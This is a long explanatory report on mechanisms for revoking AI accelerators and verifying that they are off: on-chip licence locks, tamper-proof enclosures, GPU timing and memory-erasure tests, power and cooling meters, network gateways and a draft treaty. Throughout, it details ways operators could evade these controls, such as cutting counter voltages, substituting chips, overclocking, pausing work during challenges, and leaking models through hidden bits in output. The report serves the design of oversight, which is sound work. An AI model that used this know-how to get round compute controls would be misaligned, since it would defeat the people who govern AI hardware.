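A bad random number generator might repeat its nonces, and it is hard to verify that a generator is sound. Petrie therefore describes a block that makes its nonce from its own identity number and a count of the licences it has used. The block records the count in antifuses, tiny links that a high voltage connects permanently. Daily licences for five years would use 1,825 of them. But the high voltage comes from outside the block, so an attacker who cut it off could stop the count and reuse a licence.

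Quantum computers may one day break the common signature schemes. Another kind of block avoids those schemes by sharing a 256-bit secret key with the authority. This puts a secret back on the chip, so each block needs its own key, since otherwise one stolen key could unlock many blocks.

Petrie's last variant uses no cryptography at all. In a trusted facility, the manufacturer programs 10,000 secret bits into the block and gives the authority a copy. To request a licence, the block names 50 of the bits at random, and a valid licence has to contain their values. The operator sees every licence and so gradually learns the secret. Petrie assumes monthly licences and allows for about 100 over five years, which reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. On average, the operator would then know 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the other 25:

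2²⁵ ≈ 33.6 million combinations

At one guess per second, trying them all takes 388 days, which agrees with Petrie's estimate of about a year. But this assumes that every request contains the average number of unknown bits. If the block names new bits after each wrong guess, some requests will happen to contain mostly bits that the operator knows. For each bit, the operator knows the answer half the time and guesses correctly half of the remaining time, so it is right with probability 3/4. The chance of getting all 50 right is:

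(3/4)⁵⁰ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 1.8 million (2²¹)

After five years, this kind of block would offer little protection, because at one second per try the operator would need about 20 days on average to forge a licence that lasts a month. Doubling the secret to 20,000 bits would solve the problem, because the operator would know only a quarter of it and need about 500 years to forge a licence. The authority would also have to limit how often a chip can restart, since every restart requires another licence and reveals more bits.

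### One guard in a sealed casing

The alternative to scattering the lock across the chip is to protect a single lock from physical access. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo seeking funders and research teams, set the standard that nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without leaving the chip permanently unusable. The British research agency ARIA then commissioned three reports, published in April 2025, on how to build such a system.

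*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two main parts. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect the data and instructions that pass between them. It can sign statements about what the chip has done, and its firmware can block work that lacks a licence. A secure enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the AI chip and the chip's memory. When sensors detect tampering, the enclosure erases the secrets on both chips, including the private key that signs the statements. It can also be set to disable the AI chip permanently, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

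The authority still revokes a chip by letting its licence expire, which Petrie and colleagues consider the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. It can't use this tamper response instead, because the designers keep that response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The enclosure is meant to stop the owner from bypassing the licence check.

The system can also enforce more detailed rules than on or off. A device might need a licence only for very large training runs, or it might fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that still allows small clusters or approved models to run when its licence expires. The chip would then keep computing after revocation, and the verifier would have to find out whether it was staying within the baseline.

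Petrie and Aarne suggest detecting break-ins by embedding a fine conductor in the enclosure's walls and measuring its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts the conductor. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes, and a battery would keep them working when the power is off.

Erasing the signing key is enough to prevent forged statements but not to enforce revocation, because an operator who has broken in wants the computing power and may no longer care about the signatures. If the AI chip still works, the operator can try to wire around the guarantee processor. One defence is to encrypt the chip's firmware with a key derived from the physical properties of the enclosure, so that cutting the enclosure destroys the key. But Petrie and Aarne point out that attackers who obtained the firmware just once, perhaps from a dishonest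 employee, could revive all their chips. They conclude that guarantees about future use require the enclosure to disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the check. Revocation therefore requires permanent disabling, which is optional in the general design.

Researchers have discussed three ways to make a chip destroy itself. Capacitors could send a destructive voltage through critical parts, and manufacturers could add them to existing designs. Antifuses spread throughout the chip would be highly effective, but designers would have to include them from the start. Nanothermite, a material that burns intensely when ignited, is more experimental. The 2024 memo suggests a circuit that ignites the nanothermite when power runs out, so that an attacker couldn't disable the mechanism by waiting for the battery to run down. But a spare chip that an honest owner had forgotten would also destroy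 itself once its battery ran down.

The casing also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip, and ideally nobody should ever open it for repairs. But AI hardware fails often. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A sealed rack could carry spare accelerators to replace those that fail, but one successful break-in would then expose many chips.

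Similar enclosures already protect small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the top rating under the US FIPS 140 standard. They know of no public break of any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. They still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate.

The hope in the 2024 memo was to avoid chip registries and human inspections. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought it implausible that anyone could justify trusting a technology that much before it had been widely used. They expect early versions to need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of who owns each device and where it is.

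### What reaches the verifier

Suppose the 10,000 chips in the example have embedded security blocks, and the authority stops signing nonces on 1 March. Each chip halts when its allowances run out, but the verifier receives no proof of this. A block has no private key, so it can't sign a statement that it is locked. The controller could report that every allowance is zero, but the design treats the controller as untrusted. Petrie suggests that future blocks could attest to the work they have allowed, but they would need signing keys, which attackers could try to steal.

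As in the firmware scheme, the allowance counts use rather than days, so an operator could keep a chip powered but idle and use up its last allowance in June. Petrie doesn't set a maximum, so an idle chip might accumulate several licences. A cap in each block would prevent that, and cutting the power would erase any accumulated allowance.

The main design has another weakness, which Petrie's list of attacks omits. A random nonce doesn't identify the chip that produced it, so a company whose chips have been revoked could send its nonces to a friendly firm that still has permission, and that firm could submit them as its own. The authority could limit this by issuing each firm only enough licences for its registered chips, so that the accomplice would have to idle one of its own chips for every chip it helped. The blocks that use an identity number or an individual secret key would prevent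 it altogether, because each licence works in only one block. This is another reason to mix several kinds of block on a chip.

An intact FlexHEG device can provide better evidence because it has a signing key. According to Petrie and colleagues, the guarantee processor could verify that a chip was idle or offline. If the device still had power after the licence expired, it could answer a fresh challenge with a signed statement that it had no valid licence and had done no work since 20 March. Like any attestation, the statement would cover only the time before the device signed it.

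A device that has detected tampering can't send even that, because it has erased its key. The verifier receives nothing whether the chip has destroyed itself or the operator has unplugged it or broken into it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices send frequent "all OK" signals and that someone investigate any device that stops sending them. That would tell investigators which chips to look at, but they would still have to find out why the signals had stopped.

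Neither an expired allowance nor an erased key gives the verifier a certificate that a chip is off, but the verifier can reason from what the authority has issued. If the authority has issued no licences since 1 March, and no chip can have more than a known amount of allowance left, then a chip whose lock still works can do only that much more computing. Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments could prove to one another that they had issued no licence for a device, even if nobody could inspect the device itself. This is harder than proving that a licence was issued, which a government can do by showing it. Petrie and Aarne, discussing the similar problem of unsigned firmware updates, say it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the signing key. However, a few signing devices in known places are easier to monitor than 10,000 chips in someone else's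 building.

The verifier must also have grounds to believe that the locks work. For this, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose close oversight of production. Testers would take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, check that the self-disabling mechanism triggers, and compare detailed images of the chips with the approved design. If someone had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of picking at least one would be:

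1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device would be above 99.99% if there were 10,000 of them, the number in Petrie's threat model, but only about 10% if there were 100. The testers would also have to recognise the compromised device. Sampling can reveal departures from the design, but not weaknesses in the design itself. Aarne and Petrie warn that subtle weaknesses may be especially hard to spot in physical defences, which are less open to formal proof than software or cryptography.

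### Prototypes and timing

The case for new hardware still rests mostly on designs and estimates. The 2024 memo predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. The April 2025 reports mention prototypes of some parts. One measures an accelerator's power use in detail from outside, which could help to monitor the chip. Another detects intrusion into an enclosure from changes in the radio response inside it, but the tests that Petrie and Aarne cite used only metal probes. A third, built on existing confidential computing, lets an outside evaluator test a model while each side keeps its own material secret. None shows whether a licence lock on an accelerator would survive an attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* reports no working block and takes its circuit sizes from earlier publications. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* also reports no tests of its proposal to put an open-source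 guarantee chiplet beneath an accelerator's memory stacks, where it could observe memory traffic and would be physically hard to reach.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect AI systems from attackers as capable as nation-states, recommends that contracts for accelerators require a root of trust, attestation and tamper protection. Buyers have to ask early, because designers must include these features before they send the finished design for manufacture (tapeout). Petrie and colleagues had expected demand for model security to help pay for such hardware. But these buyers want an enclosure that keeps intruders out of their own machines, and for revocation it must keep out the buyer too.

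Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in October 2026, the changeover would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. The reports' target was large-scale deployment by 2027, which fully integrated hardware could not have met even if work had begun when they were published.

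Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend that outside developers start with parts that data centres can add to existing machines, such as a modified network card and a tamper-evident casing. They think deployment could take two to four years if integration is easy. But added parts are probably easier to disconnect than circuits inside the chip, and a casing that only shows signs of tampering doesn't stop anyone from using the chip.

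The estimate for new silicon also ends when older chips stop mattering for frontier development, even if they still work. A company that lost permission to use its new accelerators could go back to its old ones, which would not have the lock.

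## The view that a challenge should test the device's behaviour, not its keys

A signed reply proves nothing once someone has extracted the chip's private key, so some researchers prefer a check that needs no secret inside the chip. The verifier sends a fresh task that only an idle chip of the right type can finish within, say, half a second, then checks the answer and how long it took. The answer should be late if the chip is also running an AI model, and late or wrong if the operator has altered the test program.

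A test of the device's behaviour could work on chips already sold, including those with no hardware attestation, and it depends less on the manufacturer's honesty than a test of its keys does. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya plans for an agreement between rival states and assumes that each may collude with all its domestic companies. Neither state would then have much reason to accept a signature that depends on the honesty of the other's chip industry.

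Researchers first developed timing tests to find malware on ordinary processors and small embedded devices. They have only recently tried the tests on GPUs, mostly for purposes other than revocation.

### A checksum against the clock

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, adapted the idea to NVIDIA's A100, from the Ampere generation that preceded Hopper. They wanted to let a customer run a program safely on a GPU whose server an attacker controls. Before the customer's program starts, a test program has to show that it has the GPU to itself and that nobody has altered it:

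1. The verifier copies the test program into the GPU's memory and sends a random starting value to each of the GPU's 108 multiprocessors, the units that do its computation.
2. Each of the program's many parallel threads reads the program's own code at pseudo-random positions and mixes what it finds into a running total, the checksum. It also mixes in the address it is reading from.
3. The GPU combines the threads' checksums into one number and returns it.
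4. The verifier computes the same number independently, compares the two, and checks whether the answer arrived within the time limit.

An attacker who has altered the code could keep a clean copy and redirect the test's reads to it, but this takes extra time because the positions are unpredictable and the altered program has to inspect every read. Running a second program alongside the test would also slow it down. The test is designed to fill all 65,536 registers on each multiprocessor, which are its fastest storage, by running 2,048 threads that use 32 registers each. A second program would push values out of the registers into memory that takes about 30 clock cycles to reach instead of 4.

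The time limit is useless if an attacker can write a faster version of the test and spend the time saved on something else. Ivanov and colleagues therefore worked out the A100's undocumented instruction format and wrote the central loop in native machine code, which reached 99% of the chip's peak performance. The loop had 428 instructions, and 100,000 passes took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. They set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average:

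0.4941 + 2.5 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.4964 seconds

They then added a single instruction that does nothing. The minimum time rose to 0.4966 seconds, 0.2 milliseconds over the limit, so the verifier would catch the change. About 0.5% of honest runs would also exceed the limit. With 10,000 chips, that is about 50 false alarms per round, and the verifier would have to repeat those tests.

An attacker could defeat this version by running an altered program in one part of memory while computing the checksum over an intact copy in another. To counter this, Ivanov and colleagues made the program use the current checksum to rewrite some of its own instructions on every pass. The A100 then had to keep fetching the changed instructions and fell to 75% of peak performance, which left spare capacity an attacker could use. An extra inner loop restored full performance, but the verifier then needed more than eight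 minutes to check a 12-second answer, even on the faster of two servers. No version combined the fine sensitivity, the defence against copying and a practical checking time. Ivanov and colleagues think NVIDIA could solve this with an instruction that clears the chip's instruction cache.

The operator of a revoked chip could also break several of the test's assumptions. One is that the verifier knows the GPU's exact clock speed. If the operator ran the clock just 0.3% fast, the program with the added instruction would take about 0.4962 seconds on average, which is within the limit. Ivanov and colleagues also trust the GPU's driver, which the operator controls, and they exclude physical attacks on the GPU chip itself.

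To measure such small delays, their verifier runs on the same server as the GPU, in an SGX enclave, a trusted execution environment in Intel processors. The GPU no longer needs a secret, but an authority abroad would have to rely on the enclave's attestation, which depends on a secret key inside a processor in the operator's building. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* lists several published attacks on SGX.

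Earlier tests of this kind have a mixed record. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) report in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that researchers found several attacks on SWATT, a checksum test for small devices, mainly because its checksum and time limits were rather ad hoc.

### Looking for a second workload

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* covers a harder case, in which the operator may have modified both the server and the GPU's firmware. It describes four tests that load different parts of the GPU, so the GPU answers more slowly if a language model is using the same part. The paper claims only that these tests can find statistical signs of use, not proof.

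In the proof-of-work test, the GPU tries one input after another until it finds one whose hash falls below a target. The solving time depends on luck, and its standard deviation is about as large as its mean. To detect a 10% slowdown at 2.5 standard deviations, the verifier would have to average about (2.5 ÷ 0.1)² = 625 puzzles. In a verifiable delay function, the GPU squares a large number over and over. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't shorten the chain. When the researchers ran 256 chains at once on a T4, a small data-centre GPU, the times varied much less than in the proof-of-work test.

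Neither task uses the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. To test these, the researchers had an H100 multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. The verifier can check the product using random combinations of its rows and columns, which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

The researchers then ran language models on the same GPUs. On the T4, a model using about 2 GB of memory slowed the hash puzzles moderately, and one using about 9 GB slowed them more. The delay functions and the matrix puzzles also took longer when a model shared the chip.

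But in these experiments the models kept running during the test. A cheating operator could instead pause the model when a puzzle arrived, solve the puzzle at full speed, and then resume. If the verifier tested each chip for one random minute a day, the operator would lose only 1/1,440 (0.07%) of its computing time by pausing. Sending puzzles continuously would prevent this, but the chips would then use a lot of power on work that nobody needs.

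The memory test is harder to evade because the chip must already hold the right data when the challenge arrives. The verifier stores 60 GB of random data in an H100's memory. At random moments, no more than two minutes apart, it requests a hash that the chip can compute quickly only if the data is still there. In tests, moving the data to the server's main memory delayed the answer by over 350 milliseconds. A model with 72 billion parameters needed so much memory that it pushed out part of the data, which also caused a visible delay. The test uses almost no power between challenges.

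A common version of the H100 has 80 GB of memory, though, so 60 GB of data leaves 20 GB free. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs only 14 GB for its weights and could stay loaded. The study also sets no thresholds and gives no rates of false alarms or missed detections, so a verifier can't yet use it to decide how late an answer must be to count as evidence.

### Filling the memory

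A verifier can deal with the free 20 GB by filling almost all the memory. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed this method, which they called a proof of secure erasure, in 2010 as a way to remove malware from small embedded devices before installing new software.

Suppose a device has M bytes of memory, of which the operating system and the test program need m bytes. The verifier sends M − m bytes of random data and later checks that the device still has them. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that holds all of it has at most this much room for anything else:

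M − (M − m) = m bytes

For a chip with 80 GB of memory and m = 1 GB, the fill is 79 GB. To keep the 14 GB model loaded, the operator would have to discard at least 13 GB of the fill, even if it could use the whole spare gigabyte. The verifier doesn't need to read everything back. It can request the contents of randomly chosen locations, each of which has a 13/79 chance of being missing. The operator's chance of surviving 100 requests is:

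(1 − 13/79)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 64 million

Smaller omissions take more requests to find. An operator who discarded only 1% of the fill would go undetected 37% of the time after 100 requests, but only 0.004% after 1,000.

Perito and Tsudik had the device compute a keyed checksum over the data. Another device with a copy of the data could compute the checksum instead, so the verifier had to isolate the device being tested, for example by jamming its communications or putting it in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. Neither would be easy in a working data centre.

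Sending the fill is also slow for large systems, so later protocols send only a short seed from which the device generates the fill. The device computes each value as a hash of earlier ones, following a graph chosen so that a discarded value takes many hashes to rebuild. Bursuc and colleagues found that the earlier protocols of this kind left too much memory unaccounted for or needed other protection. One protocol's security proof covered only 1/32 of the memory, which would leave 77.5 GB of an 80 GB chip in doubt. Another relied on part of a secret key staying hidden.

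Bursuc and colleagues designed three memory-erasure protocols that don't require isolating the device. The device first fills its memory, then answers a series of questions, each about one random block and with its own time limit. A helper elsewhere may have unlimited memory and communicate freely with the device, but it can't contribute to an answer if a message to it and back takes longer than the limit. They prove that a device that passes has, with high probability, erased all but a small proportion of its memory.

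The time limit determines how far away the helper can be. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and it must go to the helper and back. With a limit of 1 millisecond, a helper up to 100 km away could answer in time. A limit of 10 microseconds reduces that distance to 1 km.

### Wiping an AI server

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* applies one of these graph-based protocols to AI hardware. The company ran it on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and on a server with NVIDIA's H200 GPUs. It then scaled up the results to estimate figures for the GB200, a larger, rack-sized NVIDIA system.

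On the Raspberry Pi, the program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory, along with the whole attached drive. The H200 work was mainly about speed. To make stored values hard to rebuild, the device has to compute many intermediate values that it then discards. In one calculation, filling 130 GiB (about 140 GB) took more than 2,000 hashes for every value stored:

9.1 × 10¹² hashes ÷ 40.9 million per second ≈ 222,000 seconds ≈ 62 hours

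Amodo Design reduced this by dividing the memory into pieces, each with its own smaller graph. If the pieces are too small, a cheater can rebuild a missing value before the time runs out. The server's main processor could compute 40,900 hashes within the assumed limit of 1 millisecond, so the company used graphs in which rebuilding a value takes at least 65,536. The estimate for a GB200 compute tray, one of the units that slide into a rack, fell to 43 minutes. The safety margin is small. By the company's criterion, a hidden device that computed these hashes 1.6 times as fast as the main processor could rebuild a missing value in time, unless the verifier shortened the limit or used larger graphs.

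The 43 minutes don't include disks. A 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second slowed down sharply after about 12 GiB and averaged only 160 MiB per second, so filling it took about 95 minutes. At that rate, 15 TB would take:

15 × 95 minutes ≈ 24 hours

This is the source of the 24-hour figure that people often quote for the test. The figure is based on the server filling its storage at the speed of a single drive, so writing to several drives in parallel might shorten the test considerably. Amodo Design expects the memory that can't be wiped to total less than 1 GiB, once it has built a minimal operating system for the job. Another figure in circulation, more than 100 TB of a rack left unwiped, may refer to disks that a verifier would skip to save time. The company has also corrected its original post, whose wipe-time calculation left out part of the security requirement.

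### Verifying an empty computation

Even a full memory does not prove that a chip is idle. Formally, an operator and a verifier exchange messages for a fixed period, during which the operator may run one permitted computation. The verifier must detect, with high probability, whether the operator also runs any computation from a forbidden class. For a revoked chip, no computation is permitted, and the question is which forbidden computations the verifier can rule out.

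If the verifier fills M − m bytes at the start and requests them back at the end, the operator can still run anything that fits in the remaining m bytes. If m is 1 GB, that includes a language model with nearly 500 million parameters at two bytes each.

The operator can also compute using memory that is already full. A program can add its own numbers to the stored ones, work with the sums, and subtract its numbers again before the verifier checks the memory. Theorists call this catalytic computation because the memory ends up unchanged, like a catalyst in a chemical reaction. It probably doesn't help much with running a neural network, but it means that filling the memory doesn't rule out every computation that needs more than m bytes.

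A more practical trick is for the operator to move the fill to a disk, use the GPU, and move the fill back before the final check. To prevent this, the verifier has to challenge the chip throughout the period. If each challenge requires a calculation over the whole fill, and the next challenge follows at once, a chip that still holds the whole fill is always busy answering. A chip that has to fetch or rebuild part of the fill answers late.

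The server's main processor might still answer for the GPU, leaving the GPU free for other work. The questions should therefore require something that GPUs do much faster than other processors, such as multiplying large matrices. The matrix puzzles on the H100 come close, but they generate new matrices each time instead of using a stored fill. It is still unclear whether a combined test would work on an H100 if a cheater could also use the server's processor and disks.

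### Which device answered?

A test without keys doesn't show which chip did the work, since any idle chip of the same type could do it. If the verifier sent the half-second A100 test to 10,000 chips one after another, the round would take about 82 minutes, and a single free chip could answer every challenge while the other 9,999 kept working.

The verifier therefore has to test all the chips at once, including any nearby chips that still have permission to run. Amodo Design makes the same point about memory, where an attacker can move data between disks if the verifier wipes them one at a time.

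Time limits exclude only distant substitutes. In the test by Ivanov and colleagues, the limit is 2.3 milliseconds above the average time, which is enough for a signal to travel 230 km through fibre and back. They suggest shortening the test until this slack is smaller than the network delay. That could exclude a GPU in another city but probably not one in the next rack, because a signal needs only about a tenth of a microsecond to travel 10 metres and back. A faster GPU could make up for a longer delay by finishing the task early.

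Small rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic can reveal which model of GPU it is. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* proposes using these differences to rule out substitution by a different model. The proposal allows substitution by an identical GPU, but an authority that has revoked only some of an operator's chips can't allow this.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, try to identify individual chips so that people who rent GPUs can check which one they are getting. Their program measures how long each multiprocessor takes to reach different regions of memory, to produce a map that reflects the chip's physical layout. On an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours, the readings typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The measurements also revealed the design of larger chips. On NVIDIA's B200, which joins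 two pieces of silicon in one package, they showed two groups of 74 multiprocessors and a 30-cycle delay for crossing between them.

The evidence that the map identifies an individual chip is weaker. Alpay and Alpay told two chips apart with 100% accuracy, but the chips were different products, with 170 and 188 multiprocessors. A verifier with 10,000 identical accelerators would need to distinguish chips of the same model, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others.

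The map is also only a table of numbers, so an operator could replay it from any computer. To prevent this, the verifier would have to tie each measurement to a fresh challenge and be able to trust the program that took the measurement. Alpay and Alpay say their method is not tamper-proof and claim its guarantees only for cooperative hosts.

### After the test ends

Unlike a licence lock, a behavioural test does not change what a chip can do next. If all 10,000 chips pass a simultaneous test one morning, a verifier that has ruled out every substitute knows that the chips were free during the test. By the afternoon, the operator could have reloaded its models from a copy elsewhere and put the chips back to work. Ivanov and colleagues note that once a customer's program has finished, the customer no longer cares whether the GPU is still trustworthy, and can repeat the test before running another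 program. But an authority that has revoked a chip cares mainly about what happens after the test.

The authority could instead make the test permanent, requiring revoked chips to hold the fill and answer questions indefinitely so that the test itself kept them from other work. If the chips had to compute continuously, at an assumed 700 watts each, 10,000 of them would draw 7 megawatts, or about 61 gigawatt-hours a year. Occasional memory challenges would need much less power. In either case the operator would have to keep cooperating after losing its permission. If it stopped answering, the verifier would know no more about its chips than about the 60 that never replied.

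Repeated tests are more useful against an operator that wants to appear compliant, such as a government that has signed a treaty. Cankaya points out that the verifier needs to catch such a cheater only once. A cheater with a 90% chance of passing each surprise test, independently of the others, would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 in a row. However, an operator whose method always works would have no reason to stop cheating after the first test, and Cankaya warns that attackers can rehearse in secret on a replica of the system.

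Cankaya therefore gives memory wiping a supporting role. The main evidence in his design comes from devices on the network cables that record what passes between the machines. The design also requires guards, cameras and inspectors to make sure that the equipment is wired correctly and that nobody tampers with it. A verifier could then place its clock beside the chips and check that no cable leads to an idle GPU in the next room.

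## The view that only physical observation can confirm that chips are off

A working accelerator turns hundreds of watts into heat, and neither altered firmware nor a stolen key can prevent that. Some researchers therefore look for evidence outside the chip, in its power supply, cooling, network cables and rack seals. Inspectors who come to trace the cables can also check whether the chips are drawing power. These researchers are mainly concerned about governments, which may be able to extract keys or interfere with chips during manufacture.

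Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this view into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Its commentary says that current technology probably has flaws that would let chip owners bypass remote monitoring, so for now chips must be either monitored continuously on site or powered off. Scher and colleagues expect trustworthy on-chip mechanisms to take another two to five years, reusing the 2024 CNAS report's estimate because they know of no significant progress since.

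### Verified power-off and remote deactivation

Under Article VII of the draft, countries accept continuous on-site checks of every cluster with more capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s. A technical body chooses the methods, which can include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, and reruns of the work that operators declare. If the body concludes that these methods can't give enough assurance that the hardware isn't doing prohibited work, the operator must switch the hardware off, even if the body hasn't found a violation. Inspectors or other approved means must then continually verify that the hardware stays off.

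The same article mentions remote deactivation, but only as one of the on-chip mechanisms that the technical body may adopt. It would let the treaty's Executive Council disable chips if nobody could verify compliance. The draft specifically requires continual verification of the power-off but not of remote deactivation, although the general duty to accept on-site checks would still apply. With a remote command alone, the verifier would still have to find out whether the command worked.

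The decision rules differ too. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and its proactive decisions need the consent of both. If disabling chips counts as such a decision, either country could block the disabling of chips on its own territory. A power-off needs only the technical body's assessment, but either member can veto that body's decisions. So neither measure binds either government against its will. A veto would at least be visible to the other side. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a treaty could presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

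The draft leaves the procedure for a power-off to the technical body. For the 10,000 chips in the example, it could go like this:

1. Inspectors compare the serial numbers in the racks with the authority's list.
2. The operator shuts the machines down and opens the circuit breakers that feed them. Inspectors put seals on the breakers and the rack doors, so that nobody can restore power or remove a chip without breaking a seal.
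3. Inspectors fit meters to the power lines and point cameras at the breakers and racks.
4. The instruments send readings to the verifier, and inspectors return unannounced to examine the seals and look for new cables.

The first step is needed because a cold rack shows only that its contents are off. An operator could fill the racks with scrap and run the listed chips somewhere else. The draft therefore requires a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days, and 14 days' notice before anyone moves them. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

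Nuclear inspectors have long used seals and cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. It monitors over 700 declared facilities, so each has about 33 seals and two cameras on average. A 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union kept inspectors further away. They could weigh vehicles leaving a former missile plant, and x-ray some of them, but not enter the plant. Scher and colleagues think that watching a data centre from its perimeter would give only some clues about what its chips are doing. Checking revoked chips is simpler, because the verifier only needs to know whether they are doing anything at all.

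### What a power meter can show

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip, including its share of the other equipment. They give no figure for idle chips. The table below assumes 0.3 kilowatts per idle chip, including fans, processors and network switches, and 20 kilowatts for lights and instruments once the racks are off.

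| State of the 10,000 chips | Power draw |
|---|---|
| All working | 10 MW |
| All switched on but idle | 3 MW |
| 80 working, the rest idle | 3.06 MW |
| All switched off | 0.02 MW |
| 80 working, the rest switched off | 0.10 MW |

On these assumptions, a meter on the building's main supply can easily distinguish a working cluster from an idle one. It would probably miss an operator who secretly used 80 chips while the others idled, because they would raise the reading by only 2%, and the fans could do the same on a warm day. If the racks were switched off, turning on the same 80 chips would make the reading five times as high.

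But a chip without power can't sign a reply or take a memory-filling test, so for each chip the verifier has to choose between running these other checks and keeping it switched off.

An operator might bring in electricity that bypasses the meter, from a generator or a second cable. But the heat still has to leave the building. If cooling water warms by 10 °C as it passes through, carrying away 10 megawatts takes:

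10,000 kW ÷ (4.19 kJ per kg per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 240 kg, or 240 litres, per second

Sensors on the cooling pipes would therefore give the verifier a second reading that doesn't depend on where the electricity came from. The operator might also blame the extra power and heat on other machines in the building. The draft treaty calls for countries to avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers, which would make that excuse harder to use.

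Baker and colleagues want to use such sensors for a harder task, checking data centres that stay in use. The verifier would have to estimate how much power the declared work should need and check whether the total matches. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do this, and an operator could declare inefficient code to hide other work. Most of this difficulty disappears when an authority has revoked every chip in a building, because there is no declared work to account for. It returns if only some of the chips have been revoked and they share a power line with the rest.

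The sensors could be added to existing machines, but someone still has to design or select them, along with tamper-proof casings for the servers. Baker and colleagues warn that operators could probably circumvent both on-chip and external devices until much more research and testing is done.

### Recording the network traffic

A fully revoked cluster should also have no results to send. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway device to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. They meant it for centres that keep operating and need to show that they ran only the work they declared. The device handles each packet of data in three steps:

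1. It overwrites the parts of the packet's header where the operator could hide a message, such as port numbers and sequence numbers, and sends packets out on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
2. It hashes the packet's contents, in groups of packets, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator keeps the data itself.
3. If the verifier later challenges a hash, the operator must submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks the data without showing it to the verifier.

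Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters, which divide a beam of light, give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The new header values must be random, and a side that chose them alone could use them to send messages. So each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Both sides must still trust the splitters, which contain no program to corrupt, and the physical security that keeps any other cable from leaving the building.

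The device doesn't directly stop secret work inside the data centre. It is meant to keep the results from getting out. An operator could train a model on revoked chips using data already in the building, and then carry it out on a disk if the guards failed to notice. Permitted traffic can also hide secret data. Even after checking, Cankaya and colleagues estimate, a language model's output can conceal about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). For 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each, that gives:

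200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model would leak out in under three days. Revoking every chip closes this channel, because no permitted output remains to hide anything in. If 10,000 licensed chips kept running in the same building, their output could still leak up to 2 million bits per second on the same assumptions, and the model would take about 46 days to leak out. Cankaya and colleagues think that making the models' outputs exactly reproducible could reduce the leak towards zero.

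Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. But other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

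Cankaya's system overview for checks between rival states places similar taps inside the data centre, on the links that connect groups of AI servers to the outside. The taps again send only hashes to the verifier, which later selects random samples of the stored data for an audit. Each government relies on its own processors, and both may inspect the optical parts. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The design works only if both governments know where the chips are, because undeclared data centres would have no taps.

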